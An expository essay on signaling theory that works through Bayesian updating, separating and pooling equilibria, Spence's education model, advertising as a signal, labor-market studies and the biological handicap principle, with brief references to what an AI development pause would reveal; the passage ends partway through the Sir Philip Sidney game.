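# Costly signaling, cheap talk and what an AI development pause would reveal

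## Private information and how a message changes beliefs

Signaling theory is the branch of game theory that studies messages from people who know more than their audience and may want to mislead it. A seller knows a used car better than the buyer does, and a worker knows her own ability better than an employer can. Game theorists ask when the informed side can say or do something that should change the other side's mind, and by how much. Economists have applied the answers to warranties, insurance and court settlements, and biologists have applied them to antlers and birdsong. A current application is the claim that an AI company reveals it knows of a danger if it gives up revenue by pausing development.

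In the 1970s, the economist Michael Spence modelled education as a signal of a worker's ability, and the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that animals advertise their fitness through features that handicap them. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, counts these as the earliest work on signalling. The first economic papers often contradicted one another. Kreps and Sobel (1994), in *Signalling*, trace the contradictions to unstated differences in how each author had set up the situation, which theorists noticed only when they wrote the games out formally in the 1980s. The study of costless messages also took shape in that decade, when Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a better-informed party will tell a listener whose interests differ from its own. Theorists have since brought the two branches together, and Koessler, Laclau and Tomala (2025),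 in *A belief-based approach to signaling*, analyse costly and costless messages within one framework.

### A manufacturer and a regulator

Suppose a company knows whether the electric heater it makes can catch fire, but the regulator deciding whether to order a recall does not. The company is the *sender*, the party that has private information and speaks or acts first. The regulator is the *receiver*, who observes what the sender says or does and then decides what to do. The sender's *type* is whatever the sender knows and the receiver does not, here whether the heater is dangerous or safe. The regulator's *prior* is the probability it gives to danger before the company's message, and its *posterior* is the probability it gives afterward.

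Most manufacturers lose money if the regulator believes that their product is dangerous, but some gain. A company with a newer, more expensive heater ready to sell may welcome a recall of the old one, and a company that expects ruinous damages claims may prefer a recall to a string of fires. A manufacturer's warning is therefore hard for a regulator to interpret, because it may be true and may also serve the company's financial interests.

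Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the revision. Suppose that 10% of heaters are dangerous, that a manufacturer issues a warning with probability 0.6 if its heater is dangerous, and that it issues one with probability 0.1 if the heater is safe. Out of 1,000 heaters, 100 are dangerous and 60 of those come with a warning. The other 900 are safe, and 90 of those come with a warning too. The regulator therefore sees 150 warnings, of which 60 are true, and the posterior probability of danger is 60/150, or 40%. In symbols:

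P(danger | warning) = (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.4

The same calculation is shorter in odds. The prior odds of danger are 1 to 9. The *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the message is if the claim is true than if it is false, is 0.6/0.1 = 6. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 6 to 9, which is again 40%. Only the ratio matters, so a warning that dangerous makers issue 6% of the time and safe makers 1% of the time is much rarer but equally informative when issued.

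If safe manufacturers also warn with probability 0.6, as dangerous ones do, the regulator sees 60 true warnings and 540 false ones. A warning then leaves the regulator's belief at 10% (60/600), because the likelihood ratio is one. This is true no matter how alarming the wording is or how sincere the company sounds.

Silence is also informative. In the original case, 40 dangerous heaters and 810 safe ones come without a warning, so silence lowers the probability of danger from 10% to about 4.7%. The probabilities of danger after a warning and after silence, weighted by how often each occurs, average to the prior of 10%. This holds for any message and any sender, provided the receiver reasons correctly, so if receiving a message would raise the probability of danger, not receiving it must lower that probability at least a little.

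Whether a change of belief leads to action depends on the stakes. If leaving a dangerous heater on sale does three times as much harm as recalling a safe one, the regulator should order a recall whenever the probability of danger exceeds 25%. It would therefore order one at 40% but not at 10%.

### Equilibrium

Bayes' rule takes the 0.6 and the 0.1 as given. But manufacturers choose whether to warn based partly on how they expect the regulator to react, and the regulator's reaction depends on how manufacturers choose. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium, or *equilibrium* for short, is a set of strategies and beliefs in which nobody can gain by changing their own strategy and beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

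Assume a recall costs the manufacturer $5 million in lost sales. Suppose first that every maker of a dangerous heater expects $8 million in damages claims if the heater stays on sale. Such a maker prefers a recall, while the maker of a safe heater expects no claims and prefers to keep selling. Makers of dangerous heaters therefore warn the regulator, and makers of safe heaters stay silent. The regulator can infer the maker's type from the message, so it recalls the heater after a warning and otherwise leaves it on sale. This is a *separating equilibrium*, in which different types act differently.

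If the expected claims are only $2 million, this outcome no longer holds. A dangerous maker would rather pay the claims than lose the sales, so both types stay silent. The regulator's belief then stays at the prior of 10%, which is too low for a recall. In a *pooling equilibrium* like this one, all types act alike, so the receiver learns nothing from the action.

Cases in between are *partly separating*, and the warning that raised the probability of danger to 40% can come from one of them. The type now includes the manufacturer's business position along with the state of its heater:

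| Manufacturer | Number in 1,000 | Result of a recall | Result if the heater stays on sale | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous heater, large claims expected | 60 | −$5m | −$8m | Warns |
| Dangerous heater, small claims expected | 40 | −$5m | −$2m | Keeps quiet |
| Safe heater, replacement model ready | 90 | +$3m | 0 | Warns |
| Safe heater, no replacement model | 810 | −$5m | 0 | Keeps quiet |

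Each manufacturer makes the most profitable choice, given that a warning brings a recall. The regulator also does best by ordering a recall after a warning, when the probability of danger is 40%, and not after silence, when it is 4.7%. It is right to order the 150 recalls even though it knows that 90 of them will hit safe heaters. But if 540 of the makers of safe heaters had a replacement model ready, makers of safe and dangerous heaters would again be equally likely to warn, and the regulator would have no reason to act on warnings.

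The same payoffs can support more than one equilibrium. If the regulator ignores every warning, manufacturers gain nothing by warning truthfully. Warnings then carry no information, and the regulator is right to ignore them. Theorists call this outcome babbling. Sobel points out that it exists in every game where messages are free, even if the two sides want exactly the same thing, so a shared interest makes honest communication possible but doesn't guarantee it.

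### Beliefs about actions that nobody is expected to take

Multiple equilibria can also arise because Bayes' rule doesn't determine what to believe after an event that has probability zero, and several later results depend on this. Suppose that a warning label costs a manufacturer $1 million in sales to frightened customers, that a dangerous maker expects claims of $2 million, and that all manufacturers, dangerous and safe, print the label. The regulator's belief on seeing a label is 10%. If a heater arrives without one, the regulator can't use Bayes' rule to form a belief, because the formula would divide by the event's probability, which is zero.

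The outcome depends on what the regulator would conclude from a missing label. If it would suspect concealment and order a recall, leaving the label off saves $1 million but costs $5 million, so every manufacturer prints it. If its estimate would stay at 10%, manufacturers can save the $1 million without consequence, and labelling disappears. In the first case, the regulator is a receiver who, as Kreps and Sobel put it, "threatens with beliefs". Manufacturers print the label only because of the regulator's suspicion, which none of them ever tests in equilibrium.

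This freedom produces many equilibria. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) derive a continuum of separating equilibria and another of pooling equilibria in Spence's education model. Theorists have responded by restricting what a receiver may believe after an unexpected message. The political scientist Lupia (2004), in *The Democratic Dilemma*, has the receiver ignore the message and keep the prior belief, like the shrug in the heater example. Cho and Kreps (1987), in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, set out stricter tests. The best known, the intuitive criterion, rules out any sender type that could not gain from the unexpected message.

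Suppose that courts add $4 million to the damages whenever an unlabelled heater causes a fire. Under the labelling equilibrium, a dangerous maker loses $3 million: $1 million for the label and $2 million in claims. If it drops the label, it loses $5 million if there is a recall and $6 million if there isn't, so it does worse whatever the regulator concludes. A safe maker could save $1 million by dropping the label. A regulator who works this out should read a missing label as evidence of safety. Safe makers can then drop the label, so the labelling equilibrium fails.

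The criterion compares each deviation with what the types earn in the equilibrium being tested. Kreps and Sobel report the objection that if this equilibrium is in doubt, nobody can take those earnings for granted. The choice among such rules matters most for rare actions. Someone who sees an AI developer pause, having never expected it, is in the same position as the regulator holding an unlabelled box.

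### Four grounds for believing a message

A receiver can look for four things when deciding whether to believe a message. Each works by making one type of sender more likely than another to send the message.

A message can be credible because it would cost more to send if it were false. Kreps and Sobel use the example of a used car that is either good (a "peach") or bad (a "lemon"), whose seller can offer a warranty of up to four months. Suppose that a good car needs $50 of repairs a month, a bad one needs $400, and buyers pay $1,000 more for a car they think is good. A three-month warranty costs the owner of the good car $150 and the owner of the bad car $1,200, so only the first will offer it. A $500 advertisement would not distinguish the cars, because it costs both owners the same, and if it persuaded buyers, both would place it.

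A message can also be credible because the parties' interests agree. The manufacturer that expects $8 million in claims wants a recall exactly when the heater is dangerous, and so does the regulator, so the regulator can believe the manufacturer without further proof.

The receiver may be able to check the message. For example, a manufacturer can hand over test records that it could have withheld but not faked. Sobel treats checkable evidence as a limiting case of costly signaling, in which a false message is too costly for the sender to consider.

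Finally, somebody may punish lying or concealment. If hiding a known danger carried a certain fine of $4 million, the dangerous makers in the table who keep quiet would warn instead, because silence would cost them $6 million and a recall only $5 million. All 100 dangerous makers would then warn, and a maker that warns would be dangerous with probability 100/190, about 53%. The fine has to be likely as well as large. If inspectors catch only half of the offenders, the expected fine is $2 million, and silence again costs less than a recall.

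Most real messages draw on several of these at once. Sobel compares a doctor's framed diploma, a celebrity's endorsement of a cosmetic and a telephone message from an old friend. The doctor faces heavy penalties for inventing a degree. The manufacturer pays a fee for the endorsement, and the celebrity may lose some reputation if the product is bad, though the fee is also a reason to doubt the endorsement. The friend's message is nearly free, and nothing ties its content to the truth.

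Lupia and Mathew McCubbins modeled how these grounds substitute for one another. In their model, a speaker tells a voter that an option is better or worse than the alternative, and the voter is unsure whether the speaker knows the answer and shares the voter's interests. In the informative equilibrium, an informed speaker tells the truth if he shares the voter's interests and lies if his interests are opposed. If the speaker certainly knows the answer and the probability of common interests is c, the likelihood ratio of his message is c/(1−c), which exceeds one only if c is above one half. With c at 0.7, a warning about the heater would raise the regulator's 10% to about 21%, still short of the 25% needed for a recall. A speaker who knows nothing persuades nobody, even if he shares the voter's interests. Verification, penalties for lying and visible effort can make up for doubts about the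 speaker's interests.

Lupia and McCubbins tested these ideas in a survey of 1,464 people about spending on prisons. Some respondents heard no endorsement, and the rest heard that one of two talk-show hosts, Rush Limbaugh or Phil Donahue, supported or opposed the spending. Lupia concluded that a host's influence depended on how much respondents thought he knew and how often they thought they agreed with him, and that shared ideology mattered only through those two perceptions. A voter who mistakes an opponent for an ally will follow his advice as readily as a real ally's. In the model, she chooses well only if she has judged the speaker correctly or already knows enough to decide without his advice.

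## Costly signals in economics

A listener who can't judge a speaker's interests can still consider what the speaker gave up to send the message. Economists first worked this out for the job market, where employers hire people whose ability they can't observe and all applicants have reason to praise themselves. Spence showed in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how education could inform employers about ability even if students learned nothing useful.

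### Spence's model of education

Suppose some workers produce output worth 1 to an employer and others produce output worth 2. Workers know which type they are, but employers find out only after hiring them. Before applying, each worker can acquire any amount of education, y. This costs a less productive worker y and a more productive worker y/2, counting time and the strain of studying as well as money. Education adds nothing to output in this model, so it can affect wages only through what employers infer from it.

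Employers believe that anyone with at least a certain amount of education, y\*, is worth 2 and that everyone else is worth 1, and they pay wages to match. A worker therefore gets either no education or exactly y\*, because any amount in between costs her something without raising her wage, and any amount beyond y\* costs more for the same wage.

A worker without education earns 1, so a less productive worker stays uneducated if 1 ≥ 2 − y\*, or y\* ≥ 1. A more productive worker gets the education if 2 − y\*/2 ≥ 1, or y\* ≤ 2. The types therefore separate only if y\* is between 1 and 2. (At either end one type is indifferent, and the equilibrium holds if indifferent workers do what employers expect.) The table shows three thresholds.

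| Threshold y\* | Less productive worker's net pay if educated | More productive worker's net pay if educated | Who gets educated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | Both types |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | Only the more productive |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | Nobody |

With a threshold of 0.5, employers would pay everyone 2, find that many new workers produce only 1, and revise their beliefs. Spence describes hiring as a loop in which employers set wages based on their beliefs, workers decide what to study based on those wages, and the new workers' output then confirms or contradicts the beliefs. In equilibrium, the output keeps confirming the beliefs.

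Separation is expensive even at the lowest threshold. At y\* = 1, a productive worker spends 0.5 on education and nets 1.5. If nobody could signal, employers would pay every worker the average output, which is 1 + p when a share p of workers is productive. That is more than 1.5 whenever p exceeds one half. With p at 60%, everyone would earn 1.6 without signaling, whereas with signaling the productive workers net 1.5 and the others 1. Every 100 workers still produce 160 in total, but the 60 productive ones spend 30 of it on signaling. No productive worker gains by skipping education alone, because employers would assume that worker was less productive and pay 1.

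Productive workers can gain from signaling when they are a minority. If they make up 20% of the workforce, everyone earns the average wage of 1.2 without signaling, and productive workers do better under any separating threshold below 1.6. Less productive workers always lose from signaling because they no longer earn the average wage. Spence acknowledges that society may benefit if signaling puts the right people in the right jobs, though his example leaves this out. But a threshold higher than needed to separate the two groups uses more resources without improving the sorting.

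The model works because of the *single-crossing condition*, which requires that more of the signal always be relatively less costly, or more worthwhile, for one type than for the other. A worker's payoff here is w − ay, where w is the wage, y is education and a is the cost of a unit of education, 1 for the less productive type and 1/2 for the more productive. On a graph of wage against education, the combinations that leave a worker equally well off form a line with slope a. Because the slopes differ, a line for one type can cross a line for the other only once, which gives the condition its name. In general, if U(w, y) is a worker's payoff, the raise she needs per unit of education to accept a little more of it is −U<sub>y</sub>/U<sub>w</sub>, the ratio of the marginal harm from education to the marginal benefit of pay. The condition requires this ratio to be smaller for the productive type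 at every wage and level of education. A raise that would just persuade a less productive worker to study more is therefore more than enough to persuade a productive one.

Single-crossing doesn't guarantee separation, because there must also be an available signal that is worth its cost to one type and not to the other. In Spence's example, education comes only in lumps of one or three units, and the raise for having it is 1. Three units cost a productive worker 1.5, which is more than the raise. One unit costs a less productive worker no more than the raise, so she can copy it without loss.

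The difference in costs also determines how much an honest worker has to spend. Suppose the raise for being identified as more productive is 1, and a unit of education costs a less productive worker a₁ and a more productive worker a₂. The lowest threshold that separates them is 1/a₁ units, and reaching it costs the more productive worker a₂/a₁. She spends half of the raise if education costs her half as much as it costs the less productive worker, and a tenth if it costs her a tenth as much. Biologists have extended this to the limiting case, in which honest signaling costs nothing and only a cheat would bear a cost.

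### Choosing among the equilibria

Every education threshold from 1 to 2 supports a separating equilibrium, and employers who set one too high never find out from experience. If they demand 1.8, productive workers get 1.8 units of education and the others get none. No employer then meets an applicant with 1.2, so none learns how productive such a person is. Spence shows how arbitrary the result can be with an example in which men and women have the same abilities and education costs. Employers might demand 1.1 of men and 1.9 of women. A productive man would then net 1.45 and a productive woman 1.05, and each new group of workers would confirm both of the employers' beliefs.

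There are also pooling equilibria. Suppose 60% of workers are productive, and employers pay 1.6 to anyone with at least 0.5 units of education and 1 to anyone with less. A less productive worker nets 1.1 by meeting the requirement and a productive one nets 1.35, so everybody meets it. This equilibrium would hold even if education cost both types the same.

In *Informational Equilibrium* (1979), the economist John Riley proposed a way to choose, arguing that competition between employers leads to the least-cost separating outcome, here y\* = 1. If rivals demand 1.8, an employer who demands 1.2 attracts all the productive workers and none of the others, so high thresholds don't last. It is harder to rule out an employer who undercuts y\* = 1 by dropping the requirement altogether. With 60% of workers productive, it could pay everyone 1.55, attract both types and still make a profit. But a rival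 could then offer 1.9 to anyone with 0.5 units of education. Productive workers would move and net 1.65, while the less productive would stay, since they would net only 1.4 by moving. The first employer would then be paying 1.55 to workers who produce 1. In Riley's equilibrium, employers foresee this reaction and never offer the 1.55.

Cho and Kreps's intuitive criterion selects the same outcome by restricting only what employers can believe. Suppose the threshold is 1.8 and an applicant has 1.2 units of education. Even if employers took her for a productive worker, a less productive one would net only 0.8, less than the 1 she earns by staying uneducated. A productive worker would net 1.4, more than the 1.1 she nets at the threshold. Employers should therefore conclude that the applicant is productive, and once they do, no one has a reason to get 1.8. The same argument rules out every threshold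 above 1. It stops there because a less productive worker with 0.9 units would net 1.1 if employers took her for a productive one, so they can't rule her out.

The criterion also eliminates pooling. If nobody studies and everyone earns 1.6, an applicant with 0.5 units of education could net 1.75 if she is productive but at most 1.5 if she is not. Only a productive worker could gain, so employers should pay her 2, and pooling breaks down. (With three or more types the intuitive criterion is no longer enough to single out one equilibrium, and theorists use stronger tests.)

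The main objection is that the selected outcome doesn't depend on how many workers of each type there are. Suppose that only one worker in 1,000 is less productive. Without signaling, everyone would earn 1.999. In the least-cost separating outcome, the other 999 each spend 0.5 to distinguish themselves from that one worker, and they net 1.5. If that worker left the market, they would spend nothing, and it is hard to believe that one worker in 1,000 would make that much difference.

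The reasoning against pooling also undermines itself. Employers infer that a worker with 0.5 units of education is productive because a less productive worker would rather keep her wage of 1.6. But once all the productive workers have moved to 0.5, an uneducated worker earns only 1, and a less productive worker would also get 0.5 units if it still earned her 2. Kreps and Sobel report the general form of this objection. The threshold of 1 is therefore more reliable as a minimum than as a forecast. No separating equilibrium in Spence's example can have a lower threshold, but workers may end up in one with a higher threshold, or in no separating equilibrium.

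### Equal costs and unequal gains

Spence calls it a prerequisite for an informative signal that more productive people pay less for it. That is true in his model, where being taken for a productive worker is worth the same raise to everyone. In other settings, two types can separate even though the signal costs them both the same amount, c, because they gain different amounts from being believed. Let G be the gain of the type that wants to reveal itself and g the gain of the type that might imitate it. The sender that wants to reveal itself pays if c is no more than G, and the imitator stays away if c is no less than g. They separate only if

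g ≤ c ≤ G

No such cost exists if the imitator has more to gain.

The standard application is advertising that contains no information about the product. Phillip Nelson argued in *Advertising as Information* (1974) that buyers can still learn something from such advertising, because a company earns more from attracting a first-time customer if the product is good enough to bring her back. Suppose that a million people will try a new soft drink if they believe it is good, and that the maker earns $1 a bottle. If the drink is good, each person buys ten bottles over time, and the maker earns $10 million. If it is bad, each buys one, and the maker earns $1 million. A $4 million campaign would leave the maker with $6 million if the drink is good and a $3 million loss if it is bad. If the campaign cost $500,000, the maker would advertise in either case, and if it cost $12 million, the maker would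 not advertise at all.

The advertisements don't have to mention the taste. The maker could burn $4 million in public to the same effect, provided that buyers saw this and understood what each kind of maker had to gain. Theorists call any purely wasteful expense *burning money*, and they have also studied senders who combine it with free talk. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts formalised Nelson's idea in *Price and Advertising Signals of Product Quality* (1986). In their model, the maker can also signal through its price, and it chooses the combination of price and advertising that distinguishes it at the lowest cost. A maker that could prove its quality more cheaply through price alone would have no reason to waste money on advertising.

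Differences in production costs can reverse Nelson's argument. Suppose the bad drink is so cheap to make that its maker earns $3 a bottle, while the maker of the good drink earns 20 cents a bottle. Each customer buys one bottle of the bad drink or ten of the good one. With a million customers, the bad maker gains $3 million from being believed and the good maker only $2 million. The bad maker would therefore match any campaign the good maker found worthwhile, and buyers couldn't use the campaign to tell which drink was good.

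The types can also differ in both cost and gain. In general, sending the signal must leave one type better off and would have to leave the other worse off. The size of the cost isn't enough to establish this. A $100 million campaign is uninformative if both makers would earn $200 million from it. Even a trivial expense can be fully informative if the imitator would gain less than it spent.

The amount spent on a signal matters when one type of sender tends to be more willing to spend it than the other. In practice, senders of the same type vary, so some of each type may pay. Suppose that the gain from being believed is spread evenly between zero and $10 million among makers of good drinks, and between zero and $5 million among makers of bad ones. A $2 million campaign is then worthwhile for 80% of the good makers and 60% of the bad, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.3. At $4 million the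 shares are 60% and 20%, and the ratio is 3. Above $5 million only makers of good drinks advertise. But if both kinds of maker had gains spread evenly between zero and $10 million, the ratio would be one at every price, and buyers would learn nothing about quality from either a $1 million campaign or a $9 million one. For the same reason, the revenue that an AI developer loses by pausing is informative only if a developer that knew of no danger would have been less willing to lose it.

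### Tests in the labor market

Educated workers earn more, but this doesn't show that education is a signal, because they may have learned skills that employers value. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers need to compare people who have the same skills but different credentials.

In *Estimating the Labor Market Signaling Value of the GED*, Tyler, Murnane and Willett (2000) found such people among American high-school dropouts. Dropouts can earn the General Educational Development certificate, or GED, by passing five tests, and in 1990 states set different pass marks. A candidate with a lowest score between 35 and 39 and an average of at least 45 received the certificate in Arizona or Virginia but not in New York or Florida. Tyler and colleagues compared the 1995 earnings of candidates who took the tests in 1990 at ages 16 to 21.

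White candidates in this range of scores earned $9,628 on average in the more lenient states and $7,849 in New York and Florida, where they had no certificate. Some of the $1,779 gap could reflect better labor markets in the lenient states, so the researchers subtracted the $305 gap between the same groups of states among higher-scoring candidates, who held the certificate everywhere. This leaves about $1,473, or 19%, as the effect of the certificate. A second comparison, based on the four states with the lowest pass mark, gave $1,531. A third gave $907, or about 10%, which the researchers consider an underestimate because some people in its comparison group later retook the tests and passed. The estimates are imprecise. The first has a standard error of $678, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about $140 to $2,800.

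For minority candidates, the three estimates were −$1,357, $231 and −$67, none statistically distinguishable from zero. One possible reason is that many minority dropouts got the certificate in circumstances where having it was little evidence of motivation. In Florida, about 17% of the young minority men who earned it in 1995 did so in prison, compared with 4% of young white men. Tyler and colleagues also estimate that two government training programs may have accounted for 37% of the certificates earned by minority dropouts and 12% of those earned by white dropouts. If a program makes everyone take the tests, both motivated and unmotivated people end up with the certificate, and employers have less reason to pay more for it. This explanation fits the theory, but the researchers had no data on which people had earned the certificate in prison or through these programs, and they call the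 support for the training-program explanation mixed.

The design has other weaknesses. Capable candidates in lenient states may have done just enough to pass, which would make them better workers than their scores suggest. Correcting for this lowers the $1,473 estimate to $1,166 under a moderate assumption and to $612 under the most pessimistic one, and neither corrected figure is statistically significant. In the same comparison, certificate-holders also earned less than the others for the first two years and pulled ahead only later, although a signal should matter most when employers know least about a worker. Tyler and colleagues suggest that the certificate takes time to pay off, and they count any on-the-job training it leads to as part of its value as a signal.

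The results support the claim that employers pay some workers for a certificate itself, but the results apply only to people who barely passed. The researchers didn't measure whether certificate-holders are more productive. They also couldn't determine whether the certificate helps match workers to jobs or only moves income from dropouts without it to dropouts with it.

A similar test of the ordinary high-school diploma had a different result. Economists have long known that completing a degree raises earnings by more than one more year of study does, and many regard this "sheepskin effect" as evidence of signaling. Damon Clark and Paco Martorell examined it in *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma*, a 2010 working paper published in 2014. Some states require students to pass an exit exam to graduate. Clark and Martorell compared the later earnings of students who barely passed with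 those of students who barely failed, who had almost the same skills and schooling but were less likely to hold a diploma. They found little evidence that the diploma itself raised earnings.

This weakens the usual interpretation of the sheepskin effect, since people who finish school may differ from those who leave early in ways that employers can see for themselves. It doesn't show that education in general fails as a signal. Students on both sides of the pass mark had stayed in school to the end, so comparing them can't show what employers infer from staying. The comparison measures only what the certificate adds to everything else an employer knows about an applicant. A certificate may add more for a dropout, because employers have little else to judge a dropout by.

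Both studies vary who holds a credential without changing the cost of earning it. Language models changed the cost of sending a signal, and Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied the effect in *Making Talk Cheap*. They used data from Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a written proposal. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024, a period that includes ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal was tailored to the job, with some weight on general quality, and set the tailoring score to zero if the freelancer had copied almost all of the text from another application. They measured effort by the time between opening the job post and applying.

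Before ChatGPT, freelancers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it more closely to the job, and this held even when comparing proposals by the same person. A one-standard-deviation increase in the tailoring score improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by about $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. General writing quality had no statistically significant effect, which makes sense if employers were looking for effort on their particular job, since a freelancer can reuse well-written text. Freelancers took less than a minute and a half on average from opening the post to applying, so a signal can influence employers even when it takes very little effort.

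By the spring of 2024, the value of one standard deviation of the score had fallen to about $15. Because the scores had also become more spread out, the value per point fell more steeply, from about $9 to about $3. Among proposals that freelancers wrote with the site's own AI tool, those that took less time tended to score higher. The score also stopped predicting whether a freelancer would complete the job successfully. Employers still responded somewhat to tailored proposals, although the paper's abstract could give the impression that they had stopped.

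Comparing the two periods can't isolate the cause, because the average number of applications per job also rose from 29 to 63, and language models may have changed which jobs employers posted and how well freelancers could do them. Galdin and Silbert therefore fitted a Spence-style model to the data from before ChatGPT and simulated the same market without written signals. In the simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fall by 5%, and employers end up slightly better off because the lower wages more than offset the loss from hiring weaker workers. These figures are predictions for a market in which proposals are useless as signals, and they depend on the assumption that tailoring a proposal took abler freelancers less effort before ChatGPT.

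Spence's model predicts this decline when imitation becomes easy. But language models reduced both the effort of writing a tailored proposal and the difference in effort between strong and weak freelancers, so the data can't show which change mattered. *Labor market signals* (2026), a study of cover letters, found that language models improved the letters of weaker applicants most. The improvement didn't lead to more interviews, because it was mostly in standard passages that recruiters gave little weight. When recruiters learned that applicants were using the models, they valued good letters that people had written themselves more.

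## Costly signals in animal communication

Spence's workers compare wages with the cost of studying. Animals can evolve similar signals without calculating anything, because an inherited way of signaling spreads if the animals that use it leave more offspring. Biologists measure costs and benefits in *fitness*, roughly the number of offspring an animal leaves. The biological counterpart of an equilibrium is an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, one that no rare alternative can outdo once the whole population uses it.

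### Zahavi's handicap and its first critics

Charles Darwin argued that peacocks have long tails because peahens prefer them, but he didn't explain the preference. The geneticist Ronald Fisher suggested in 1930 that a preference could sustain itself, since a female who chooses a male with the preferred trait has sons whom other females will want. Zahavi (1975) objected in *Mate Selection* that females judge males on several features at once, so a female who kept following one feature after it stopped indicating quality would end up with a worse mate than females who ignored it.

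Zahavi proposed instead that the peacock's tail is a test. It makes a male easier for predators to see and slower to escape them, so a male that survives with a long tail is probably of high quality. Zahavi also argued that such ornaments must be burdens. Natural selection would have given the tail the best length for survival before females had any preference, so any change that female choice then made would reduce survival. He applied the idea to behavior too, citing warblers that sing from exposed perches and kittiwakes, a kind of gull, that fight for sites in the middle of the colony while well-protected ledges elsewhere stay empty. He offered these cases as possible interpretations and said they didn't prove the principle.

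The biologist John Maynard Smith pointed out in 1976 that a female who picks a handicapped male also passes on the handicap. Suppose 80% of strong males and 40% of weak ones survive to breed if they have short tails, but only 60% and 10% do if they have long ones. If strong and weak males are equally common at birth, 86% of the surviving long-tailed males are strong, compared with 67% of the short-tailed ones, so a long tail is evidence of strength. But if sons inherit both their father's tail and his strength, only 53% of a long-tailed male's sons survive, compared with 67% of a short-tailed male's. A female therefore loses by choosing a long-tailed male unless her sons' tails win them enough extra mates, as in Fisher's explanation.

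*The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) reviews three early models of Zahavi's argument, none of which supported it. It also cites Richard Dawkins's reply that, by this logic, males should evolve to have only one leg and one eye.

Zahavi proposed a different version in 1977, in which each male adjusts his ornament to his condition and weak males don't grow a large one. In later work he claimed that waste itself makes a signal reliable, and that signals evolve under "signal selection", which favors waste over efficiency. Biologists have called all of these ideas the "handicap principle", which explains much of the later argument about whether the principle is true.

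### What Grafen proved

Most biologists accepted the principle only after *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (Grafen, 1990) gave it a mathematical form. In the model, each male has a quality, q, that females can't see and an advertising level, a, that they can. Natural selection shapes both how much males of each quality advertise and how females infer a perceived quality, p, from that advertising. A male's fitness, w(a, p, q), depends on all three quantities, and females do best by judging males correctly.

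Grafen assumes that more advertising lowers a male's fitness if the females' opinion of him stays the same, and that a higher opinion raises it. If w<sub>a</sub> and w<sub>p</sub> are these two marginal effects, his remaining condition is that

−w<sub>a</sub>/w<sub>p</sub> falls as q rises

The ratio is the improvement in the females' opinion needed to exactly offset the harm to a male of advertising slightly more. Better males need a smaller improvement, which is the single-crossing condition from Spence's model. Grafen proved that under these and some technical conditions, there is a stable pair of rules in which better males advertise more and females judge every male correctly.

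He also proved a converse, which he called the main handicap result. Suppose that a signaling system is stable, that males benefit when females have a higher opinion of them, and that better males advertise more. Then females judge males correctly, advertising slightly more would cost every male something, and the ratio falls with quality, at least near the levels males actually use. If females misread the signal, a better way of reading it would spread. If more advertising cost nothing, males would do more of it to raise females' opinion of them. And if a worse male needed no more compensation for advertising than a better one, he would advertise as much.

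One of Grafen's examples shows how expensive honesty can be. A male of quality q survives with probability q at the lowest advertising level, which is 1, and with probability q<sup>a</sup> at level a. The number of mates he gets if he survives is proportional to a power of p, here p³. If the worst males have a quality of 0.2, the stable level of advertising is 1 − 3 ln(ln q / ln 0.2), which gives these results:

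| Quality | Advertising level | Chance of survival | Fitness (worst male = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 20% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 9% | 7 |
| 0.8 | 6.9 | 21% | 68 |

The best male cuts his chance of survival from 80% to 21% by advertising. A male of quality 0.5 who copied him would attract as many females but survive less than 1% of the time, and his fitness would fall from about 7 to less than 3. The best male's survival also depends on how bad the worst males are, because each male has to outdo those just below him. If the lowest quality were 0.05, the best male would advertise at 8.8 and survive only 14% of the time.

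In the table, the males that advertise most survive slightly better than those that advertise least, and those in the middle do worst. A biologist who compared ornaments with survival across a population could therefore miss that advertising lowers a male's chance of survival. Grafen warns against such comparisons because the males differ in quality as well as in ornament. A better test is to change a male's ornament and see how it affects his survival.

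Grafen concluded that he had vindicated Zahavi. His models do support the version of Zahavi's idea in which males adjust their ornaments to their condition, but they don't support the claim that waste alone guarantees honesty. Grafen notes that a signal could not work if it were equally costly to good and bad males. His converse concerns the cost of advertising slightly more, not the total cost a male has already borne to reach his present level.

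### The Sir Philip Sidney game

Grafen's model covers senders who always want to seem better than they are. Relatives often have more interests in common, and Maynard Smith devised a game in 1991 to study communication between them. He named it the Sir Philip Sidney game, after the Elizabethan poet and soldier who was fatally wounded in battle and, according to legend, gave his water to another wounded man.

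The sender is either needy or healthy, and the donor can't tell which. Without the water, a needy sender loses a and a healthy one loses a smaller amount, b. A donor that gives the water away loses d, and asking for it costs the sender t. Sender and donor are relatives, and each counts the other's losses at a fraction r, their relatedness, which is one half for full siblings. (Maynard Smith multiplied chances of survival. Adding up losses, as here, keeps the logic and simplifies the algebra.)

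Suppose that donors give water to senders that ask and to no others. A sender that asks loses t itself and rd through its relative, or t + rd in total. One that stays silent loses a if it is needy and b if it is healthy. Needy senders therefore ask and healthy ones don't if

b ≤ t + rd ≤ a

When the donor decides, the sender has already paid t, so this cost doesn't affect the decision. Giving costs the donor d. Refusing costs it ra if the sender is needy and rb if the sender is healthy. If only needy senders ask, the donor does best to give when asked and keep the water otherwise, provided that

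rb ≤ d ≤ ra

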